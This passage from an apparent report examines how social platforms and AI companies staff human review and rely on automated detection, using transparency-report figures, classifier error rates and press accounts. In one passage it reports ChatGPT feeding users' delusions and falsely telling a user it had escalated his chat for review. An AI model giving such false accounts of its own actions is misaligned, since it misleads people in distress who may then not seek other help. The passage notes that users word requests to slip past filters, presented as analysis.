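| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Hate-speech enforcement more than doubled over the same months because Facebook had extended its automatic tools to more languages. If a company had reported only a total across categories, that increase could have hidden the sharp drop in self-harm enforcement.

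Rosen explained the difference by saying that people judged self-harm and child exploitation posts and also helped improve the technology that finds copies of them. Without reviewers, Facebook lost their decisions and some of the material its software needed. It also could not always offer appeals, and it stopped measuring how often users saw violent or sexual content. It therefore had less information about its errors when it was likely to be making more of them.

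Instagram's figures had recovered by the autumn, although Rosen wrote that review capacity was still reduced. Giving the remaining reviewers the most sensitive content first helped, as did better software, but the counts don't show how much each contributed. They measure enforcement rather than harm, so they also don't show how many more people saw self-harm posts that spring.

### Languages with almost no reviewers

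A total headcount can hide large gaps in language coverage, because a reviewer who reads only German cannot assess a threat written in Latvian. The next table gives the number of Meta's reviewers for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The TikTok and YouTube figures are for the second half of 2024 and come from *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate.

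| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 310 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| German | 635 | 532 | 250 |
| French | 606 | 509 | 276 |
| Italian | 343 | 290 | 175 |
| Danish | 23 | 15 | 19 |
| Slovenian | 13 | 37 | 16 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| Latvian | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 3 | 17 | 10 |

Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. TikTok had no reviewers for either language in the first half of 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). TikTok (2024) could still state that its staff covered at least one official language of every EU country, because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland.

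X, formerly Twitter, had the widest gaps in language coverage. Its first EU report, from late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators, of whom 81 worked mainly in German, 52 in French, 20 in Spanish and two in Italian (Zhong, *Report shows that Twitter only has a handful of moderators*). *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of reviewers with the amount of content in each language and also found major gaps at X, LinkedIn and Snapchat, especially in southern, eastern and northern Europe.

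Languages with fewer users need fewer reviewers, but user numbers don't fully explain the differences in staffing. Facebook had about 1.1 million monthly users in Latvia, or 367,000 for each Latvian-language reviewer. Germany and Austria together had about 58,000 per German-language reviewer, and Croatia had 41,000 per Croatian-language reviewer. Three reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week can cover at most 90 of the week's 168 hours. Keeping one person reading at all times takes six.

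In its defence, Meta says reviewers can judge much content without knowing the language. It has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, and can move staff between countries in a crisis. YouTube listed 5,747 reviewers who work without regard to language. Such reviewers help with pictures, but someone still has to understand a threat written in Estonian. In 2020 Facebook gave reviewers translation software for languages they did not know. Today's language models translate far better, so having few reviewers who know a language is less of a handicap than it was. Slang and local references can still mislead a reviewer who depends on a translation.

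The available error figures do not show how much these gaps matter. Meta reports the share of automatic removals that it later restored, which was 6.4% for Estonian and 18.5% for German. The software may have been more accurate in Estonian, or fewer Estonians may have complained, or Meta may have rechecked fewer Estonian decisions. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software missed, where a shortage of speakers would probably do the most damage.

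### Cuts, higher thresholds and automation

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed about half its staff, but the cuts would be hard to see in a count of reviewers. Barrett put Twitter's moderators at about 1,500 in 2020, and X reported 2,294 for the EU alone three years later, though the two figures may not cover the same types of workers. Reviewer counts also leave out the engineers who build detection tools and the specialists who write the rules, so a platform can lose many of them without its reviewer count changing.

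X's later reports are hard to rely on. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. In the EU's database of individual decisions, X also reported that it made nearly all its decisions without automation, even though it made them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible.

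In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, and that it would generally wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. It also raised the level of confidence its software needed to remove a post. Meta said it made the changes because its systems were making too many mistakes and taking down too much harmless content. One objection is that the software then misses more abuse, and the people targeted have to report it themselves.

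The EU figures are consistent with less automatic enforcement. Software made 72% of Facebook's hate-speech removals in the period covered by Meta's February 2025 report, and 49% in the first half of 2025. Meta had also rewritten its hate-speech policy, so the new thresholds may explain only part of the fall. The number of reviewers assigned to EU languages rose slightly between the two reports, from about 7,750 to about 7,930, so Meta does not seem to have used the change to shrink that part of its workforce, at least in the first six months.

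TikTok moved most clearly from people to software. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a cut of 41%, according to figures from Kroet and Social Media Today. Most or all of the cut came before 2026, when TikTok added 64 people. TikTok said in October 2024 that software removed 80% of the videos that broke its rules, up from 62% a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, it made 94.1% of its removals without human review. The figures do not show which jobs software took over, since a company can also move work to other contractors or countries.

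TikTok says it uses people for context and technology for scale. Its *Digital Services Act* (2025) put the accuracy of its moderation at 99.2% for the first half of 2025, slightly better than before the largest cuts. But Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 91.8% accuracy for its automated systems in the following six months. The error rate is unlikely to have risen tenfold so quickly, so the two figures probably measure different things.

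Accuracy is a poor measure when nearly all posts are harmless, because software that leaves harmless posts alone is right almost every time. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated systems in the same half-year, but a recall of only 52%, so they missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same kind of test. The platforms have not published evidence that would show whether replacing reviewers made them miss more violations.

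Critics of automated moderation worry most about context. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million decisions by eight large platforms and found that software made the vast majority of them and applied them uniformly across Europe. Uniform treatment is efficient for spam but risky for a phrase that is an insult in one country and a joke in another. In 2020 Claire Wardle of First Draft, a group that studied misinformation, gave the example of a rambling three-hour conspiracy video, which even a person might struggle to judge. Current models can read a long transcript in seconds, so length is no longer much of an obstacle. Ambiguity is still a problem, and human reviewers will increasingly be left with ambiguous cases.

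### What applies to private chats

A chatbot company that loses reviewers or gets a surge of flags will face the same choice as YouTube, between missing more misuse and punishing more innocent people. It should decide in advance which error it prefers for each kind of harm. YouTube's rule on strikes is worth copying. Software can refuse a request or show a warning on its own, but a person should review an ambiguous conversation before it leads to a ban. Software was much weaker in 2020 than it is today, so YouTube's 50% overturn rate doesn't predict the rate a chatbot company would see. But the company will still need a way to notice when its automatic decisions get worse, and YouTube could not rely on its appeal rate for that.

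Facebook's experience also suggests keeping people in reserve to review the most serious harms. Its full-time employees were too few, or too new to the work, to prevent the fall in self-harm enforcement. An AI company could train staff from other departments before an emergency and let them practise on real cases.

Language coverage may be harder for a chatbot company than for a platform. At six reviewers per language, covering the EU's 24 official languages alone would take 144 people. In the earlier example, 54 reviewers were enough to read every flag from the better detector. Multilingual reviewers and good machine translation would reduce the 144. The large pools of reviewers who don't need to know a particular language would be little help, because chats are mostly text.

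Platforms save a lot of work when users post copies of the same content, because once a reviewer has judged one copy, software can find many of the others. After the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, users uploaded versions of the killer's video to Facebook more than 1.5 million times. But when someone plans an attack with a chatbot, the conversation is new, and a decision about it doesn't settle any other case. Reviewers also can't judge a month of messages in 30 to 60 seconds, so a company that used Facebook's workload targets would hire far too few people.

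In 2025 Meta stopped using software to look for some violations and relied on users to report them instead. A chatbot company cannot do the same, because few people report their own misuse. Outsiders can also test a social network by collecting posts. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 posts that its readers thought the company had misjudged, and Facebook admitted to 22 mistakes. The sample was not representative, but it exposed errors that the company had not found. Journalists cannot collect strangers' chatbot conversations in the same way, so an AI company has to pay people to look for the cases it missed.

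## How many people AI companies assign to review

Public accounts of OpenAI's staffing don't say how many people review misuse. The company calls the reviewers who handle threats to others "a small team", and a press investigation describes "a tiny group". The larger numbers in the news, such as hundreds of contractors, mostly refer to people who rate the chatbot's answers rather than police its users. It is still possible to estimate roughly how much a small team could handle.

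### What is known about OpenAI's reviewers

In August 2025, OpenAI described the team that reviews one queue, for users who seem to be planning to harm other people, as "small". That is probably a fair description, since OpenAI has little reason to understate the size of its safety staff. OpenAI trains this team on its usage policies and lets it ban accounts.

OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes other employees who decide whether suspected child abuse images are illegal, review violations that may lead to someone losing their account, hear appeals, and search for scams. It doesn't give the number of people in any of these jobs or explain whether the same people do several of them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions that the law's reporting duties extend to "human moderation resources", but it gives no headcount either and refers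 readers to separate data files.

The stricter EU rules may not reveal much about how many reviewers OpenAI has. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each language, but the European Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine. OpenAI could therefore argue that it doesn't have to publish a table of these numbers, as Meta and TikTok do.

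*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a press account from the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Its main figure is Sarah, a former worker who used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living".

OpenAI and its critics agree on the rough size of the group, though they may not be describing the same one. "Tiny" is a journalist's word, and a former worker can describe only the period before she left. Arithmetic supports the claim that such a group would fall behind. Spending ten seconds on each of a million messages would take about 2,800 hours, or a week's reading for 93 people, so a tiny group that faces millions of messages has to leave most of them unread.

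Reviewers may reach a conversation too late because it waited in a queue, in which case more staff or a better order of review would help. The software may also have flagged it only after the user had acted, in which case more reviewers would not have helped. A manager can tell which problem is worse by recording, for every serious case, when the user wrote the worrying message, when the software flagged it, and when a person opened it.

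### What a small team could handle

"Small" is too vague a team size for calculating a staffing ratio, so the next table uses hypothetical headcounts. It also uses ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and the earlier assumptions of 30 reading hours a week and five minutes per flag.

| Reviewers | Weekly users per reviewer | Flags read per week | Reviewers on duty at any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million | 3,600 | about 2 |
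| 50 | 24 million | 18,000 | 9 |
| 200 | 6 million | 72,000 | 36 |
| 7,200 | 167,000 | 2.6 million | 1,286 |

OpenAI would need 144 reviewers to match Facebook's ratio in 2009, when a dozen people covered 100 million users. It would need 7,200 to match the 2020 ratio, shown in the last row, which is too many to call a small team. Its team for threats is therefore almost certainly spread far more thinly over its users than Facebook's reviewers were in 2020. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Facebook's reviewers dealt with every kind of rule-breaking, from nudity to spam, and OpenAI's phrase refers only to its team for threats.

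A small team could be large enough, depending on how accurate the detector is. Suppose one weekly user in 100,000, or 12,000 people a week, shows signs of planning serious violence. If a perfect detector flagged each of them once, 33 reviewers could read all the flags. The better of the two detectors in the earlier example would require 65 reviewers, and the worse one about 3,400. An outsider therefore can't tell from a team's small size alone whether it is overwhelmed.

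The estimate is firmer for child abuse material, because OpenAI publishes the number of reports it makes. It made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 4,900 a week, containing 126,226 pieces of content, roughly one per report. Under the procedure in the 2024 report, a human moderator looks at each image a classifier flags before the company reports it. Reviewing 4,900 images a week would take three people at one minute per image, or 14 at five minutes. If half the flagged images turned out to be legal, the company would need twice as many people. Known images that software recognises by their hashes may take less time. This duty could plausibly occupy a small team, even though such images are among the quickest material to judge.

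Cases that might go to the police are much rarer but take far longer. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. About a dozen employees reportedly debated what to do about the Tumbler Ridge user. If every referral took a dozen people one hour each, referrals would take 180 hours a week, which is all the reading time of six reviewers. Most cases presumably need fewer people, but the team also has to consider cases it decides not to refer.

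### Contractors who read chats without policing them

In September 2026 two reports showed that many more people read private chats than the phrase "small team" suggests. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, used leaked documents and real prompts. It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The documents showed contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

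These contractors work as raters, and OpenAI's setup makes it hard for them to do more than that. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details from the conversations, though it admits that some get through. A contractor who comes across a plan for a murder therefore can't tell who wrote it. Removing names protects privacy, but a company with hundreds of people reading real conversations should give them a button that sends alarming ones to the safety reviewers, who can look up the account. Otherwise a contractor may read about a planned attack and be unable to do anything about it.

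Hiring more people to read chats, for either purpose, also adds to the privacy problem. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects personal data must tell people about such sharing. On that reasoning, OpenAI can't leave it to its contractors to tell users.

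In the second report, *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, Cox (2026) found from internal documents that Microsoft contractors read what people type into the Copilot assistant and look at the images they upload. The contractors see many requests for sexual images. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

OpenAI has used outside readers since before ChatGPT existed. In late 2021 it signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, to label disturbing text. The labels were used to train a filter, not to investigate the people who had written the text. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, which summarises a Time magazine investigation, reports that around 36 workers did the job. Four of them told Time that it had left them "mentally scarred".

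The Sama contract gives a reading speed, which few sources do. Each worker was expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. That pace is slower than Facebook's 77 seconds per flag and faster than the five minutes assumed here for a chatbot. The passages were separate, and a reviewer who has to follow a conversation over several weeks will need longer, so for serious cases five minutes is more likely to be too low than too high.

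Expert advisers are also easy to miscount as reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, and by October it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. They advised on how ChatGPT should answer people in distress but did not work as reviewers.

| Company | People | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "A small team" | Review apparent plans to harm others | Stated by OpenAI |
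| OpenAI | "A tiny group" | Read disturbing messages | Press account featuring a former worker (Pulitzer Center) |
| OpenAI | Hundreds of contractors | Rate ChatGPT's answers | Press, from leaked documents (Cox) |
| OpenAI | More than 170 experts | Advise on answers to people in distress | Stated by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, through Sama | About 36 workers | Label text to train a filter | Press, from workers (PC Gamer) |
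| Microsoft | Contractors | Read Copilot prompts and images | Press, from internal documents (Cox) |
| Anthropic | Human reviewers | Improve the models | Confirmed by the company to Cox |

Only the first row certainly describes safety reviewers, and it has no number.

Chatbot reviewers at Google, Meta and X are hard to count for a different reason, which is that these companies also run social networks or video sites. The thousands of reviewers at YouTube and at Meta check public posts and videos, so we can't tell from their numbers how many people, if any, read flagged conversations with Gemini or Meta AI. The same is true of X's moderators and Grok. OpenAI's "small team" also can't be used to estimate staffing at a company such as Character.AI, where users' conversations with invented characters may need a different kind of review.

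### What the teams were looking for

Review teams mainly find what their employer tells them to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

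That spring, ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions that lasted for weeks or months. OpenAI was scanning for several other kinds of harm but did not see the scale of this one. According to The Star's copy of the same article, one of the first signs came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

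Detection achieves little if nobody has the job of acting on it. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). The tools could recognise the problem, so the weak point may well have been that no one was assigned to look for it.

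When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chat. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler calls these false promises. They could do harm in an emergency, because someone who believes a reviewer is already responding may not call anybody else.

The transcripts for this one user run to more than a million words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to read them. In such cases, reviewers would have to rely on summaries and flagged passages.

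By October 2025 OpenAI was monitoring for distress among its users and had published estimates of how common it was. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* adds these up to roughly three million users. A team sized for fraud rings and propaganda could not have read that many cases. When a company starts monitoring for a new kind of harm, it should also decide whether people or software will handle the flags, and how many more people it will need.

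Investigators tend to specialise even more than reviewers. An OpenAI event page (2026) lists Ben Nimmo as a principal investigator and Albert Zhang as an investigator who focuses on threat actors in China. Such specialists can recognise a propaganda campaign that a general reviewer would miss, but they are unlikely to come across a lone user planning a shooting.

### Can automation make up for a small team?

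A company with few reviewers can argue that headcount is a poor guide to safety because its model and classifiers handle most misuse. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and stresses that the company enforces its rules through technical systems as well as written terms. A model can refuse a request within seconds, at any hour, without a queue.

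If ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make a bomb, it prevents some harm that a reviewer could only have discovered afterwards. OpenAI reports that it cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80% with the help of 170 experts. In May 2026 it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, did 52% better at responding safely in cases of harm to others and 39% better in cases of suicide and self-harm.

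These percentages don't show how often the model still fails. An improvement of 52% could mean that safe answers rose from 60% to 91%, or from 30% to 46%. A cut of 65–80% leaves 20–35% of the original failures. Safeguards are weaker in long conversations, so these need separate tests. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

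A safer model also doesn't shorten the reviewers' queue, because the scan looks at what the user writes. A question about how to hurt someone without leaving evidence triggers the same flag whether ChatGPT answers or refuses. Better answers may persuade some people to seek help, but someone still has to decide whether to warn anybody.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The service relies on both software and reviewers, and is supposed to alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger. Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families, tested it by posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One, posing as a 13-year-old girl, talked for 15 minutes about having cut herself and wanting to cut deeper. Another wrote about needing a plan "to end it" in a 30-minute conversation. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that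 no alert came, even after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

The group sent more than 4,000 prompts, and some of the other protections worked. But it tested the alerts in only a few long conversations, so the results don't give a failure rate or show which step failed. The software may not have flagged the chats, the flags may have been stuck in a queue, or a reviewer may have decided against an alert. More reviewers would fix only the queue. Still, these conversations were explicit, and a parent would reasonably expect to hear about them, so they are good evidence against assuming that automation makes up for a small team.

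A count of reviewers leaves out the people who shape a model's behaviour, though a company that relies on that behaviour also depends on them. Gizmodo reported that Andrea Vallone, who helped determine how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis, was due to leave OpenAI at the end of 2025. Losing several such specialists could make the service less safe without changing the number of reviewers.

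Headcount is most useful for estimating the maximum number of cases that people can review. Twenty reviewers who each read 360 flags a week can judge 7,200 cases a week, or one for every 167,000 ChatGPT users. With that many users, a company with 20 reviewers could have a person check every serious threat only if its software selected those 7,200 cases from more than a billion users without missing the dangerous ones.

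## Where automated detection goes wrong

A company with few reviewers depends on software to pick out the cases they should read. The software's accuracy depends mostly on what it has to recognise. It is very good at finding copies of a picture that somebody has already identified as illegal, but much worse at telling whether a person who writes about violence means to commit it.

### Matching known images

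Hash matching, which looks for copies of known abuse images, uses two kinds of digital fingerprint, or hash. An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Software that compares perceptual hashes treats two images as the same if their hashes differ by less than a set amount. A looser limit flags more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

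Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports come from this method. The table, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), shows the reports the company sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026.

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
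| Other signs of exploitation | 193 | 1% |
| Not explained | 254 | 2% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The 193 other reports cover grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child. These cases require the most judgement, and the small number of reports doesn't mean they are rare. A conversation has no fingerprint that software can match against a list, so the software has to interpret it.

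Hash matching rarely flags material wrongly. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching had flagged in the EU, or 0.54%, according to the European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). The Commission also gives a false-positive rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools, but this isn't comparable with Google's rate because it is a share of all files scanned, not just those flagged. Mistakes can still come from errors in the hash list, so Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn have analysts check the hashes.

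A classifier is needed to find images that nobody has catalogued, and software that looks for suspicious patterns in text is needed to find grooming. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses both. Its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases that its tools flagged in 2024, down from 20% a year earlier. Yubo calls the remaining 87% its accuracy, but under this report's definitions it is precision. That figure doesn't measure how much grooming the software missed.

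### Why report counts don't measure abuse

OpenAI sent the same US centre 126,597 reports in those six months, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. ChatGPT has several times as many users, and OpenAI scans the images it generates as well as those people upload, while Anthropic describes its scanning as covering uploads. A company that installs a better classifier will also file more reports, even if its users behave as before. The difference in reports therefore does not show that ChatGPT has eight times as much abuse.

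Microsoft's figures show how a count can mislead. The company identified over 32,000 abuse images and videos worldwide in 2023 and over 26,000 in 2024, a fall of almost a fifth. But it also scanned fewer items, 9.6 billion instead of 11.7 billion, so the share identified stayed at 0.00027%, or about one item in 370,000. This rate excludes any abuse material the tools could not recognise.

Counts of different kinds of report can also move in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of files in the US centre's reports concerning the EU fell from 5.2 million to 2.7 million, while its reports of grooming rose from 7,691 to 106,069. The counts don't show whether offenders changed their habits or companies started looking for grooming and reporting it.

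### Judging what people write

Researchers have tested text detectors most thoroughly on hate speech and on collections of harmful prompts. Planned violence and fraud in private chats are harder to study because outsiders can't access the conversations. The existing test results still partly apply to these chats, since a chatbot's classifier also has to separate offensive or alarming words from harmful ones.

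*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing test sets into one. Each contributed about 200 items, half of them harmful, and every model had to decide whether to flag each item. The next table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
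| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |

Llama would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, while OLMo would give them a short queue but miss more than half of the harmful items. The models' different thresholds for flagging explain only part of this difference. OLMo and gpt-5.4-mini flagged about the same share of harmless items, but OLMo missed almost three times as many harmful ones.

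None of these is a leading model today, and the best current ones would probably do better. Small models are still relevant because software that scans a billion conversations has to be cheap. The percentages don't apply directly to a chatbot's traffic, because Hu's test sets include harmless prompts that researchers wrote to look dangerous. Ordinary requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas would set off far fewer false alarms.

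Hu also tested specialised moderation models, known as guards. They raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harm of the kinds they were not designed to cover. A company that buys a guard should therefore check the guard's list of covered harms against the company's own rules.

Sending people only the items the software was unsure about reduced the remaining errors for every model in Hu's tests, but the size of the reduction depended on how well a model's confidence separated its mistakes from its correct answers. All six general-purpose models were also overconfident, Llama most of all. On harmless items, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points, so many of its false alarms would look like clear violations. Adjusting the confidence scores brought them closer to the models' actual accuracy but left the items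 in the same order, so it would not change which ones a reviewer with limited time should read first.

Detection software performs worse on real posts than on curated test sets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. None of the classifiers tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many harmless ones.

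The classifiers were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2%, so a moderator who started at the top of the list would find hate far faster than one who read at random. Ranking helps less with a chatbot that has a billion conversations a week, because 3.2% of them would be 32 million.

The same study suggests which tasks are easy in practice. Five months after the tweets appeared, scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to be gone, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was close to zero. Twitter's priorities may explain some of this, but scams and adult content are also easier to recognise than hate speech, which often depends on who is speaking about whom.

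Intent is even harder for models to judge. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) split the question "is this harmful?" into separate criteria. When models judged surface features, false alarms far outnumbered missed cases. In one dataset, when the answer depended on the writer's intent or on whether the text gave usable instructions, the models mostly made the opposite mistake and missed harmful cases. In another dataset, on the same criteria, GPT-5.2 flagged too much and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged too little. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is strict in one test will be strict with the company's own users.

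### Error rates published under EU law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, which should in principle let outsiders compare detectors. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the second half of 2025, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing what each platform tested.

The figures themselves contain a clue. If a platform measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same set of items, the three together determine what share of those items broke the rules:

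- share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the overall error rate, and the denominator is the number of errors, including both misses and false alarms, per item that broke the rules. The last column below gives the result.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
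| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook seems to have tested its software on something like ordinary content, nearly all of it harmless. TikTok seems to have used a sample in which almost everything broke the rules, perhaps videos that its software or its users had already flagged. A sample of flagged videos would leave out violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 93.8% recall probably overstates how much it catches. Facebook's 52% is lower but may well be the more realistic figure. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions, because precision and recall that high would put accuracy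 at nearly 90% or above.

The figures are also hard to compare across languages. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke theirs down by country, although the instructions asked for a breakdown by language.

The error ratios that companies report under the rules on child abuse material are similarly confusing. Meta's ratio for 2024 was 0.12% and Google's was 0.54%, but the two measure different things. Google counted the flags that its reviewers rejected, while Meta counted the decisions it reversed after users appealed. Users appealed only about 5% of Meta's decisions, so its figure leaves out any mistakes in the rest.

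The European Commission rightly says that its new reporting template makes it easy to compare how many decisions platforms take, but the template doesn't make their accuracy easy to compare. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". He argues that large platforms already measure precision and recall internally and could publish them. A regulator would also need to specify the sample, because the same software can score 52% or 94% depending on what it is tested on.

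AI companies' reports under this law have a narrower scope. Anthropic's first report covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. OpenAI warns that its data may not be comparable with data from other services or from its own earlier reports.

### Fiction, quotation and research

Detectors often flag writing about harm as if it were intended to cause harm. A complaint about a slur, for example, may repeat the slur. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring tweets that were not hateful were merely rude, while others quoted hate speech to discuss it.

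The confusion is likely to be more common on a chatbot, where people bring drafts, homework and research. A criminology student might, for example, paste twenty threatening letters from court records into ChatGPT and ask it to sort them by motive. Almost every sentence in the conversation would be a threat. The only evidence that the student is harmless would be the request at the top, and a classifier that scores messages one at a time may score the letters separately from that request.

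More capable models can still mistake discussion of gender for sexism. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested how well models detect sexism in several Arabic dialects and found that GPT-5.6 Terra could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Smaller models trained for the task could instead miss sexism phrased as advice or praise. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also found that AI moderators had trouble with implicit bias.

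Some of these false alarms come from the instructions rather than the model. When the researchers gave a model a broader definition of sexism than the human labellers had used, false positives increased. People also disagreed about many comments, and treating the majority view as correct counts a defensible minority opinion as an error. A company should therefore write its policy for the classifier in the same terms as its policy for reviewers, and look separately at the cases where reviewers disagree.

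Reviewers should treat a fictional framing as evidence and weigh it against the rest of the conversation. Exempting everything framed as fiction from automated detection would be a poor remedy, because some users adapt their wording to whatever a filter lets through.

### Harm spread over many conversations

The dismissed employee from the first section asked in a single chat about the car park and about hurting someone. If he had asked about them in separate chats a week apart, a detector that checks one conversation at a time would have processed an ordinary question about parking and, separately, an ambiguous question about violence.

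OpenAI's safety summaries are notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect every later conversation that relies on it. If a note records a novelist's plot as a real plan, an innocent question about train times may look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which reduces the damage.

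OpenAI developed the notes to help ChatGPT answer more safely. They would be just as useful to reviewers, who could see in a few lines why a harmless-looking message deserved attention. Reviewers should also be able to open the original messages, because they could not otherwise find errors in the notes.

Remembering more helps with some harms more than others. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm but by only 16% in cases of harm to others. A suicidal person often expresses distress during the conversation, but someone who plans to hurt another person may ask only practical questions. Finding patterns that span several accounts requires the investigators' methods, since no single user's history contains them.

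### Languages the software knows less well

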